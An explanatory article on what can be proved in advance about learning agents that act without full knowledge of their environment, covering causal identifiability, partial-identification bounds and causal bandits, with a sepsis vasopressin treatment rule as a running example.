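# Limits on verifying learning agents that act with incomplete knowledge of their environment

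## What it means to verify an agent that does not know its environment

The verification of learning agents is the study of what people can establish in advance about systems that choose their own actions and keep learning from the results. It draws on causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect), learning theory and the theory of computation. An *agent* is any system that chooses actions based on what it has observed. Its *environment* is everything that determines the results of those actions, and its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, or to a probability for each action. To *verify* a claim about the agent's behaviour is to establish it from stated evidence and assumptions, either with certainty or with a stated probability. This is difficult because a learning agent never knows its environment completely, and the people who must approve it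 often know little more.

### A treatment rule at a new hospital

Septic shock is a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat it first with norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) derived a rule for when to start vasopressin using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program searches for the actions that produce the most reward over time. The program used only existing records, from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. For each hour of a patient's stay, it had 14 measurements that changed over time, a choice of whether to start vasopressin, and a reward that combined survival with signs such as blood pressure and organ function.

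The team then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of them would have been given vasopressin, compared with the 31% who actually received it. No doctor in the study acted on the rule, but when a doctor's choice happened to match it, the patient's odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment.

Suppose another hospital wants to install the rule and let it keep updating on that hospital's patients. What could anyone prove beforehand about deaths there?

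One obstacle is *distribution shift*, a change between the environment in which an agent was trained or tested and the one in which it acts. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) separates two forms of it. In the first, the new hospital admits a different mix of patients, which statisticians can partly correct for by reweighting the old records if they have reliable information about the new mix. In the second, the same patient responds differently because the care around the drug is different, and reweighting does not help. Practice varied in the vasopressin study: Pittsburgh doctors added the drug at a norepinephrine dose about four times as high as California doctors did. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) points out that the recommender can also cause a shift, because its presence may change how staff treat patients before and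 after the decision it advises on.

The other obstacle is that doctors had reasons for choosing the treatments in the records. It would remain even if the new hospital were a perfect copy of the old ones.

### Two ways to model the hospital

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes an environment as states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, built one from 20,496 intensive-care admissions of patients with sepsis. The state summarises the patient's current measurements, the action is a treatment, and the next state depends only on those two. Given the true probabilities, calculating the best policy is routine. But the probabilities are estimated from records of treatments that doctors chose. They describe what will happen when the agent chooses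 only if the state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

A *structural causal model* makes that condition explicit with a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved factors. A *causal graph* shows the model as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an *intervention*, written do(x), as replacing the equation that normally sets X with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged. P(death | vasopressin) is the death rate among patients whose doctors decided to give the drug, while P(death | do(vasopressin)) is the death rate if every patient received it. The two differ when there is a *latent confounder*, an unobserved common cause of treatment and outcome. Kalimouttou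 and colleagues name the source of the infection and the time at which doctors brought it under control as possible confounders missing from their data.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) contains nearly the smallest possible example of two causal models that fit the same data but predict different results from an intervention. It has three yes-or-no variables, C, A and Y. A always copies C in both models, while Y copies A in the first and C in the second. If C is severe illness, A is vasopressin and Y is death, and half the patients are severely ill, both models produce records in which half the patients received the drug and died and the other half did neither. Withholding the drug from everyone, written do(no vasopressin), lowers the death rate to 0 in the first model, where the drug causes the deaths, but leaves it at 1/2 in the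 second, where the illness does.

That death rate is not *identifiable* from these records. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024) defines a quantity as identifiable if any two models in the class under consideration that agree on all data of the available kind also agree on the quantity. The death rate would still not be identifiable if the records included the severity of each illness, because no severely ill patient ever went without the drug.

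### Four separate questions

People who call such an agent safe, or say that it has learned its job, may have any of four things in mind.

What the agent can *learn* depends on its data. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns n patients to each of two thresholds for starting vasopressin, then keeps the threshold with the better survival rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of keeping a threshold that is worse by ε or more to at most exp(−nε²/2). For a margin of five percentage points and a 5% risk of error, 2,397 patients per threshold are enough. This is a *PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee* that, after a computable number of samples, the result is close to the best possible with high probability. It assumes that the patients are independent draws from one population, and it covers only the choice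 made at the end of the trial.

Guarantees about the agent *while* it is learning concern the patients it treats along the way. *Regret* is the shortfall of an agent's result against that of a reference policy, usually the best one. If survival under the two thresholds differs by five percentage points, the trial just described gives 2,397 people the worse threshold, and its expected regret is about 120 lives. Most learning theory requires only that regret per decision shrink towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this target assumes no single mistake is too harmful.

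An *observer* has a different problem, because they see the agent's behaviour and must guess what produces it. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical system that has learned exactly what each of two treatments does to its patients. They construct two internal models that both fit everything the system has seen and done. For patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure, one model favours the first treatment and the other favours the second. The observer therefore cannot predict which treatment the system will choose for these patients, even though its choice may be definite.

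Finally, verification is limited by what a checking procedure can *compute*. Even when the checker has the agent's full program and an exact description of the hospital, which together determine the answer, working it out may take longer than anyone can wait. And if the agent may be any program at all, no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether the agent will ever take a given action.

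The answer to one of these questions can be good while the answer to another is bad. The randomised trial above ends with a sound choice of threshold but a large regret. An agent that always copies the doctors has no regret relative to them, but it may learn nothing.

### The two-model argument

Many of the impossibility results in this field rely on a *two-model argument*, which presents two possible worlds that give the same evidence but require different answers. For example, an agent with two levers has pulled the left one a thousand times, with a small, steady gain each time, and has never pulled the right one. The left lever works identically in worlds H and F. The right lever is harmless in H, where it yields one unit more than the left, but fatal in F.

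1. The two worlds differ only in what the right lever does. Nobody has pulled it, so every possible record of the thousand pulls has the same probability in H as in F.
2. A decision rule takes the record as its input, perhaps with some coin tosses. The same input gives the same output, so the rule pulls the right lever with some probability p, and p is the same in both worlds.
3. In H the correct choice is to pull, and the rule errs with probability 1 − p. In F the correct choice is to refrain, and it errs with probability p.
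4. The two error probabilities add up to one. In at least one of the worlds, then, the rule errs at least half the time.

These steps hold for any number of pulls and any rule, however clever. The same arithmetic applies to a checker who must label the right lever "safe" or "unsafe".

The argument also applies to a cautious agent, though caution may be sensible. Suppose death is a loss of L units. An agent that pulls with probability p then has an expected loss of 1 − p in H and pL in F. The larger of the two is smallest when p = 1/(1 + L), which is about 1% for L = 100. An agent that follows this rule rarely dies in F, but it forgoes 99% of the available gain in H.

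*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that the same argument applies to hospital records, even though doctors somewhere have tried most treatments. For any sequence of treatments, if there is some chance that a recorded patient received a different one, then a second world exists that reproduces every recorded trajectory but gives different results when everyone receives that sequence. The second world keeps the outcomes of patients who did receive the sequence and changes what *would have* happened to the others if they had received it, which was never recorded.

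### Two kinds of ignorance

*Sampling error* is the gap between the pattern in a finite set of records and the pattern that unlimited records would reveal. More data of the same kind gradually removes it, but halving the typical error takes four times as many patients. In the vasopressin study, the rule's estimated advantage over the doctors on 628 California patients had a 95% confidence interval from −48 to 129 in units of reward, which is compatible with harm. On the validation data as a whole, the interval narrowed to between 15 and 52.

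Non-identifiability remains no matter how many records are collected. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor could fully explain the lower mortality only if it shifted both agreement with the rule and mortality by more than 45%. Whether such a factor exists is a medical question. Ten times as many hospital records that omit the same factor would make the 0.81 estimate more precise but would not help show how much of the lower mortality the treatment caused. The added precision may even do harm by making people more confident in a biased number. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, found that treatment policies learned on the assumption of no hidden confounding can leave patients worse off when that assumption is false.

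### Three ways out

The two-model argument requires two worlds that are both admissible, that produce identical evidence, and that differ in whether the claim is true. Each way of avoiding the argument's conclusion removes one of these three conditions.

New data from an intervention can distinguish the worlds. An effect that cannot be identified from observation alone can still be found by intervening, as *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) notes of a simple confounded graph. Researchers at Intermountain Health in Utah ran such an experiment for vasopressin. They randomised groups of patients to a lower or a higher threshold for adding the drug and later switched each group to the other threshold, as PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes. According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), the trial included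 3,959 adults at 13 hospitals and found no significant difference in survival or recovery over 28 days. This result counts against the simplest reading of the 0.81, that starting earlier saves lives. The trial did not test the California rule, which chooses when to start the drug for each patient and might do better than both thresholds. Experiments are also not always safe to run, and in the lever example the experiment itself may be fatal.

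*An added assumption* excludes one of the worlds. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, studied computer simulations of patients with sepsis and asked when hospital records are enough to certify that a simulation correctly predicts the effects of treatment. In principle they are enough if no unmeasured factor influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. Randomising treatment guarantees this condition, but Cornish and colleagues warn that it will rarely hold otherwise. Nor can anyone confirm from the records alone that it holds. If that were possible, the records would also be enough to determine the effect of the treatment, and the two-model argument shows that they are not.

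*A weaker claim* is one that holds in both worlds. "The left lever did no harm in a thousand pulls" is such a claim. Another is a range that contains the unknown effect, which can often be determined even when the effect itself cannot. Cornish and colleagues looked for errors by deriving conditions that any correct simulation must satisfy and testing those conditions against the records. These tests can show that a simulation is wrong, but not that it is right.

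### A theorem about a class of environments

An impossibility theorem of this type states that for every agent, or every checker, some environment in a given class makes it fail. The proof works only if both worlds belong to the class. An engineer who knows that a mechanical interlock keeps the right lever from hurting anyone can exclude world F, so the proof does not apply to that machine.

Plaut and colleagues prove both an impossibility result and a guarantee for an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In general, any algorithm that asks at a rate falling to zero does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even when the mentor could have avoided catastrophe with certainty. But they also give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that ordinary methods can learn. The theorems are consistent because the second covers fewer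 environments.

Someone therefore has to show that the actual hospital belongs to the smaller class before the guarantee for that class applies there. If the records fit equally well inside and outside the class, the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the protocol of a randomised trial or knowledge of how the machine was built.

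## What observational data can and cannot say about the effects of actions

Unlimited hospital records would eliminate sampling error, so an agent trained on them could learn exactly how often each combination of symptoms, treatment and outcome occurs when doctors choose the treatments. To predict what would happen if the agent chose the treatments instead, it needs assumptions about cause and effect that the records often cannot confirm. Without those assumptions, the records still limit the answer to a range, but the range is usually wide.

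### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided causal questions into three levels. The first, *seeing*, covers what one observation implies about another, as in P(survival | drug). The second, *doing*, covers the effects of interventions, as in P(survival | do(drug)). The third, *imagining otherwise*, covers counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

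*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calculates answers at all three levels for an invented disease. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to it. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills everyone else. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they can see hypertension, which occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in none of the others. They give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest.

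In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Yet if everyone received the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The records differ from these figures because the doctors chose well whom to treat. Among untreated patients who died, only 2% would have lived with the drug, and among untreated patients who lived, 89% would have died with it. An agent that mistook the correlation for the drug's effect would treat everyone, and survival would fall from 44% under the doctors' choices to 25%.

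### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

A higher level *collapses* to a lower one in a given environment if every structural causal model that matches the environment on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level ones. If doing collapsed to seeing, a learner could work out the effect of every action from passive records. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that collapse almost never happens in environments with finitely many variables and no causal loops (the *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*).

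"Almost never" here means with probability zero. A finite list of probabilities, one for each combination of counterfactual outcomes, determines everything a model implies at all three levels, so each list is a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space has zero probability of being one of them.

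Experimental data sometimes determine every counterfactual, as when a coin toss assigns treatment and patients recover exactly when treated. Observational data are never enough to determine the effects of all actions, because every environment has an alternative model that matches the observational data but differs on those effects. If some variables affect others, the alternative uses a single hidden factor to set all of them together, with the same joint frequencies, so that acting on one never changes another. If no variable affects any other, the alternative adds an influence that does not change the observational data.

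Such an influence is easy to build from two fair coins per patient. In environment A, the first coin decides whether the patient gets the treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers. In environment B, patients get the treatment when their coins match, and recover when the first coin lands heads. The treatment in B would also cure patients whose first coin lands tails and second lands heads, but they never receive it because their coins don't match. Both environments produce the four combinations of treatment and recovery equally often, but treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 1/2 in A and raise it to 3/4 in B.

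The theorem compares exact probabilities, so it applies even to a learner with unlimited passive data. Any number of further records would fit A and B equally well. Bareinboim and colleagues note that extra computing time does not help either. A very capable learner therefore has no advantage over a simple one unless it has knowledge from another source.

Observational data can still answer some questions about actions, since the theorem guarantees only that they leave at least one such question open. For example, if every patient in the archive received the drug, the records show exactly what giving it to everyone does. Restricting the class of models can also make more questions answerable. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a result that observational data determine the whole model if there are no latent confounders, all relationships are linear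 and the noise does not follow a bell curve.

### Graphs that passive data cannot tell apart

Researchers can look for causal structure in records by examining patterns of independence among variables. Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other.

Bareinboim and colleagues use the chains X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X to show that graphs with identical independences can imply different effects of actions. To illustrate this with numbers, suppose X, Z and Y are yes-or-no variables. In the first chain, X is a fair coin flip, Z copies X with a 10% error rate, and Y copies Z with a 10% error rate. In the reversed chain, Y is the coin flip, Z copies Y, and X copies Z, with the same error rates. In the fork X ← Z → Y, Z is the coin flip, and X and Y each copy it with a 10% error rate. All three graphs give the same probability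 to each of the eight possible records, and in all three X and Y are independent given Z. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 82% in the first chain and 50% in the reversed chain and the fork.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. These classes are small on average if there are no causal loops or latent confounders and every graph is equally likely. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, prove that relaxing any of these assumptions can make the expected class size grow exponentially with the number of variables. In one of their three settings, the only change is that the random graphs are sparse.

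An intervention on Z distinguishes the three graphs in the example. In the chain, setting Z to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 to 90% and leaves the probability that X = 1 at 50%. In the reversed chain, it raises the probability for X and leaves Y's unchanged. In the fork, it raises both. An agent that can act may be able to choose such experiments. Passive records contain only cases in which Z's usual causes set its value.

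### Adjusting for what the doctors saw

For someone who already knows the causal graph, passive data can be enough. The most common method is *back-door adjustment*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula calculates the outcome rate among people with X = x for each value of Z, then averages these rates, weighting each by how common that value of Z is in the whole population. Z may be one variable or several, and it must satisfy the two conditions of the *back-door criterion*. X must not affect anything in Z, directly or indirectly, and Z must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths carry association between X and Y that X does not cause.

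In the invented disease, one such path runs from the drug back to hypertension, then to resistance, and then to survival. Conditioning on hypertension blocks this path, even though nobody has recorded resistance.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Without hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

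Weighting the two rows by their shares gives 25% with the drug and 40% without it, which are the true effects of treating everyone and treating nobody. The raw comparison was misleading because 74% of treated patients had hypertension, against 3% of untreated patients.

The adjustment is reliable only if the graph is correct. Bareinboim and colleagues also give a second model that produces the same records, including hypertension, but in which the drug has no effect and survival is 44% no matter who receives it. In this model, a latent confounder influences both the doctor's choice and the outcome, so adjusting for hypertension no longer blocks every confounding path. Because the records are the same, the formula still returns 25% and 40%, and an analyst could not detect the error from the data.

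### Proving that no formula exists

Pearl's *do-calculus* is another way to derive effects from observational data, besides adjustment. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Each rule applies when the graph, with certain arrows removed, implies a certain independence.

1. Add or drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
2. Exchange an action for an observation, where doing and seeing have the same implications for the outcome.
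3. Add or drop an action that has no effect on the outcome.

The back-door formula takes three lines to derive. Conditioning on Z gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). Rule 3 turns the last factor into P(z), because X does not affect Z. Rule 2 then turns do(x) into x in the remaining factor, because Z blocks the back-door paths.

The rules also reach effects that adjustment cannot. Suppose a latent confounder influences both a drug and survival, but the drug works entirely through its measured concentration in the blood, Z, which the confounder does not affect. Nothing measured blocks the path through the confounder, yet the effect is identifiable:

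P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

The analyst finds the drug's effect on concentration, then the effect of concentration on survival, and combines the two.

Pearl conjectured that the three rules, with ordinary probability, are *complete*, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the observed distribution, some sequence of the rules finds a formula for it. Two teams proved this independently. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, start from an algorithm that groups variables linked by latent confounders and works through the groups. It returns a formula if the effect is identifiable and otherwise stops without one. They then show that the rules can reproduce every step of the algorithm. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl gave the other proof, and their *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008) extends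 the approach to counterfactuals.

Because the algorithm is complete, its failure means that two models exist with the same graph and the same observational data but different effects. The simplest case is a drug X that affects survival Y while a latent confounder affects both. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two such models. In each, half the patients get the drug and a quarter of those survive. In one model, all the untreated patients would have survived with the drug, so treating everybody yields 5/8 survival. In the other, only a quarter of them would have survived with it, so treating everybody yields 1/4. The proof of impossibility applies only to the assumed graph, since a different graph might make the effect identifiable.

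Whether the do-calculus can find an answer also depends on the form of the data. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst has several partial datasets instead of one joint record. X and Z share a latent confounder, X affects W, and Z affects T. The analyst knows the joint distributions of X with Z, X with T, and Z with W, and wants that of W with T. The known distributions allow only one answer, but no sequence of do-calculus rules produces it. The proof uses a special case in which a single number measures the association within each pair. The association of W with T is the product of those for X with T and Z with W, divided by that for X with Z. If X and Z are independent, this formula divides by zero, although W and T are then independent too. The do-calculus can only produce a single arithmetic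 formula valid for every model, and none exists. With yes-or-no variables, two formulas would cover both cases, so the gap is narrow here. Still, an analyst who pools partial datasets and finds no derivation has not proved that the effect cannot be determined from the data.

### Bounds that need no causal assumptions

An analyst with no trustworthy graph can still use partial identification. The economist Charles Manski published the basic argument in 1990. Let Y = 1 mean survival, and divide the population into people who received action x and people who did not. If everyone received x, the first group would do exactly as the records show and contribute P(Y=1, X=x) to overall survival. The records contain nothing about how the second group would have done under x. They contribute nothing if all of them would have died, and P(X≠x) if all would have survived. Therefore

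P(Y=1, X=x) ≤ P(Y=1 | do(x)) ≤ P(Y=1, X=x) + P(X≠x)

Suppose 60% of patients received the drug (X = 1). Of all patients, 45% received it and survived, and 10% survived without it.

| Action | Observed survival rate | Lowest survival if everyone got this action | Highest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug (X = 1) | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |
| No drug (X = 0) | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 |

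The observed survival rates favour the drug by three to one, but the two ranges overlap, so the records do not determine which action is better. Among 1,000 such patients, it is possible that the 400 untreated ones would all have died with the drug and the 600 treated ones would all have survived without it. In that case, treating everyone would save 450 people and treating no one would save 700. If instead the untreated patients would all have survived with the drug and the treated ones would all have died without it, the figures would be 850 and 100. The survival rate from treating everyone minus the rate from treating no one can therefore lie anywhere from −0.25 to 0.75.

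Different numbers would not have shown whether the drug has an effect. Subtracting the highest value for no drug from the lowest value for the drug gives the lower end of the interval for the difference, −P(Y=0, X=1) − P(Y=1, X=0), which is never above zero. Subtracting the lowest value for no drug from the highest value for the drug gives the upper end, P(Y=1, X=1) + P(Y=0, X=0), which is never below zero. The four probabilities add up to one, so the interval always has width 1 and always includes zero, as *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) also states. Zero is always included because any set of records is compatible with a world in which each patient's outcome would have been the same under either action.

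The range for a single action is as wide as the share of people who did not receive it. In the vasopressin study, 31% of the validation patients received the drug, so the range for giving it to all of them would span 69 percentage points. For an action nobody has taken, the range runs from 0 to 1. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that if outcomes have no limit in either direction, the argument yields no bound on the average. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, apply the same arithmetic to missing data in a May 2024 election poll, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded. Without assumptions about the others, his support lay between 0.7% and 99.4%.

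### Assumptions that narrow the range

An *instrument* is a variable that influences which action people receive but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the 60% treatment rate comes from two doctors who each see half the patients, where Doctor A treats 90% of them and Doctor B treats 30%. If a rota assigns patients without regard to their condition, both doctors see the same kind of patient, so the effect of treating everyone must lie within both the range allowed by Doctor A's records and the range allowed by Doctor B's.

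Suppose that 66% of A's patients receive the drug and survive, and 2% survive without it. For B the figures are 24% and 18%, which match the totals in the table. Between 66% and 76% of A's patients would survive if all of them received the drug, since A left only 10% untreated. Between 18% and 48% of B's patients would survive if none of them received it, since B treated 30%. The drug therefore improves survival by at least 18 percentage points (66 minus 48), assuming that neither doctor's shifts have a sicker mix of patients. This assumption would have been false if the two doctors' ranges for either survival rate had not overlapped, but the overlap does not confirm it.

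Another approach assumes a limit on the strength of hidden confounding. Dominitz and Manski describe *bounded-variation* assumptions, which cap how much average outcomes under an action can differ between people whose outcomes under it are on record and people whose outcomes are not. In the example, suppose the two groups' survival rates differ by at most δ for each action. Survival with the drug is then at least 0.75 − 0.4δ, and survival without it is at most 0.25 + 0.6δ. The drug's advantage is at least 0.5 − δ, so it remains the better action unless the hidden difference can reach 50 percentage points, and whether a difference that large is plausible is a medical judgement.

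Kallus and Zhou's method for learning treatment policies uses a related limit on how far an unmeasured factor can shift a patient's odds of receiving treatment. *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (2025) derives the narrowest possible bounds under that limit for many quantities besides the average effect, including the average welfare a policy produces.

Partial knowledge of the graph can also be enough to identify an effect. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) gives a formula for effects within subgroups when the analyst knows only a Markov equivalence class and some background facts, such as which of two variables came first. In the example of the three graphs over X, Z and Y, one such fact is enough. If X is known to affect Z, only the chain X → Z → Y remains, and the effect of X on Y is identifiable. If Z is known to affect X, both the fork and the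 reversed chain remain, but X has no effect on Y in either, so the effect is known to be zero. The formula assumes that the data include every relevant variable. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) gives a condition under which an effect is identifiable even when several equivalence classes remain possible.

Records alone are often not enough to test these assumptions, just as they are not enough to confirm the absence of hidden confounding. Ibeling and Icard prove a similar general result for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. No amount of data can verify an assumption strong enough to allow that step in general, even if the order in which the variables occur is known.

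Researchers often try to rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated patients by measuring more variables. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the assumption of no hidden differences becomes more credible as researchers record more background variables. Dominitz and Manski reject this as a general rule and worry that users of machine learning will rely on it because their datasets have so many variables. The back-door criterion shows that adjusting for an extra variable can introduce bias. Suppose one hidden factor influences treatment, an unrelated one influences survival, and both influence a laboratory result. The raw comparison of treated and untreated patients is then correct. Comparing only patients with the same laboratory result creates an association between the two hidden factors, which makes the adjusted estimate wrong.

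## What an agent can learn by intervening when the causal graph is unknown

An agent that can act can run experiments that are missing from its records. But each experiment uses a trial, and trying a poor action loses reward. Knowing the causal graph can save trials, because the agent can skip some actions and use the result of one action to learn about others. An agent without the graph has to discover part of it, assume part of it, or learn without using it.

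### How many trials it takes to tell two actions apart

A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among actions, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. The agent sees only the result of the arm it chose. Suppose a treatment succeeds with probability either 0.5 or 0.5 + ε, and the agent must find out which. These two worlds produce slightly different evidence, so the two-model argument does not apply directly. A *change-of-measure argument* extends it by calculating how slowly the evidence that distinguishes the two worlds builds up.

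1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly an observation from one distribution favours it, on average, over another. For one trial with success rates of 0.5 and 0.5 + ε, it equals −½ ln(1 − 4ε²), or about 2ε².
2. The divergences of independent trials add up, so n trials have a divergence of about 2nε².
3. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, any rule for deciding between the two worlds has error probabilities that add up to at least ½ exp(−divergence).
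4. If neither error probability may exceed 5%, the divergence must be at least ln 5, which requires about 0.8/ε² trials.

For ε = 0.05 the agent needs at least 321 trials, and for ε = 0.01 at least 8,046. By Hoeffding's inequality, an agent that simply checks whether the observed success rate is above or below 0.5 + ε/2 needs at most about 6/ε² trials, which is within a constant factor of the minimum.

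The same calculation limits regret. With K arms and T trials, some arm is tried at most T/K times. If that arm is better than the rest by about √(K/T), T/K trials are too few to identify it reliably. The agent then loses about √(K/T) on a large share of its T trials, so its regret is of order √(KT). No algorithm can guarantee a lower order of regret in every environment.

The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm comes close. It adds to each arm's average reward a margin that shrinks as the arm gets more trials, then chooses the arm with the highest total. *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* (Bilodeau, Wang and Roy, 2022) gives its regret as at most 2K + 4√(2KT ln T) for rewards between 0 and 1, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero as T grows. Under *linear regret*, the total loss grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per trial does not approach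 zero. All these bounds assume that the loss from any one trial is limited, which is false where exploring can do irreversible harm.

The number of arms becomes a problem when an agent can intervene on several variables at once. If the agent can set each of ten yes-or-no variables to either value or leave it alone, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible interventions.

### What the causal graph saves

Finnian Lattimore, Tor Lattimore and Mark Reid introduced the *causal bandit* in 2016. It is a version of the bandit problem in which the actions are interventions in a structural causal model and the reward is one of the model's variables. After each action, the agent observes the other variables as well as the reward.

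De Kroon, Belgrave and Mooij (2020), in *Causal Discovery for Causal Bandits utilizing Separating Sets*, illustrate the advantage with a video game. The player presses a button, an animal appears, and the game awards points that depend only on the animal. Suppose button A produces a giraffe and 10 points, and button B then produces a giraffe and 5 points. An ordinary bandit algorithm would value A at 10. A player who knows the graph would average the two giraffes and value A at 7.5. In general, if S is the animal and Y the score, then

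E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_s E[Y | s] P(s | do(a))

Every trial that produces a giraffe improves the estimate of the reward for a giraffe, whichever button the player pressed. *Causal UCB*, an algorithm that applies this idea, has regret of order √(MT), where M is the number of values S can take. With 100 button combinations and four animals, the order of the regret falls from 10√T to 2√T. Lattimore and colleagues studied an agent that is not penalized for exploring and is judged only on its final choice. Bilodeau and colleagues report that in this setting the result's dependence on the number of actions can improve exponentially, provided that the probabilities in the graph are sufficiently balanced.

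These results assume that the agent already knows how likely each button is to produce each animal. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) prove in *Causal Bandits* that without any such knowledge no algorithm can improve on the ordinary worst-case rate, though approximate knowledge is sometimes enough to do so. Particular environments can be easier than the worst case. Abouei, Shahverdikondori and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution*, consider an agent that must find the best of several doctors, who affect patients only through the treatments they prescribe. Their algorithm has to learn both how often each doctor prescribes each treatment and how often each treatment works, but in experiments it still needed fewer trials than methods that ignored the prescriptions.

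If there are no latent confounders, an agent with the full graph can share even more information across interventions, because each trial gives it information about every variable it did not set. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) presents algorithms that use this, but their gain depends on the environment, and their worst-case guarantee does not assume any.

### When setting the direct cause is a mistake

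A graph can also show which interventions are not worth trying. If the reward shares no latent confounder with any of its causes, the best plan is to set all its direct causes to their best values. Any other intervention produces some mixture of values for the direct causes, and a mixture cannot have a higher average reward than its best component.

A latent confounder can make this plan fail. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024) give an example with two hidden fair coins, U1 and U2, in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*. The xor of two inputs is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

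X1 = U1, X2 = X1 xor U2, Y = X2 xor U2

The direct cause of the reward Y is X2. But U2 enters twice and cancels out, so Y always equals X1 as long as nobody intervenes on X2.

| Intervention | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| X1 = 1 | 1 |
| X1 = 0 | 0 |
| X2 = 0 or X2 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Both variables, any values | 0.5 |

When the agent sets X2, X2 no longer carries information about U2, so the reward is as random as a coin toss. An agent that controls both variables does no better than one that controls neither.

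Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim worked out in 2018 which interventions remain worth trying in such graphs. They call these interventions *possibly optimal minimal intervention sets* (POMISs). A set is minimal if no variable in it is redundant, and possibly optimal if setting its variables is the best action in at least one model that fits the graph. The procedure for finding a POMIS considers only the reward and the variables that affect it. It starts with a group containing just the reward, adds every variable linked to the group by latent confounders, then adds every variable that members of the group affect, and repeats both steps until the group stops growing. The direct causes of the group that lie outside it form a POMIS. Repeating the procedure on the graph as it would look after each possible intervention gives the complete list.

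In the example, the group starts as Y and gains only X2, because of the confounder. X1 is the only direct cause outside the group, so {X1} is a POMIS. Intervening on X2 stops the confounder from affecting it, so the group is Y alone and {X2} is also a POMIS. The agent must keep {X2} as an option because the graph does not determine the equations. If Y copied X2, setting X2 to 1 would always earn 1, while setting X1 would earn 0.5. The agent can still discard five of the nine possible interventions, namely doing nothing and the four ways of setting both variables.

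*Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) extends these sets to agents with several rewards. These agents may also need to consider variables other than a reward's direct causes when that reward shares a latent confounder with a variable that affects it.

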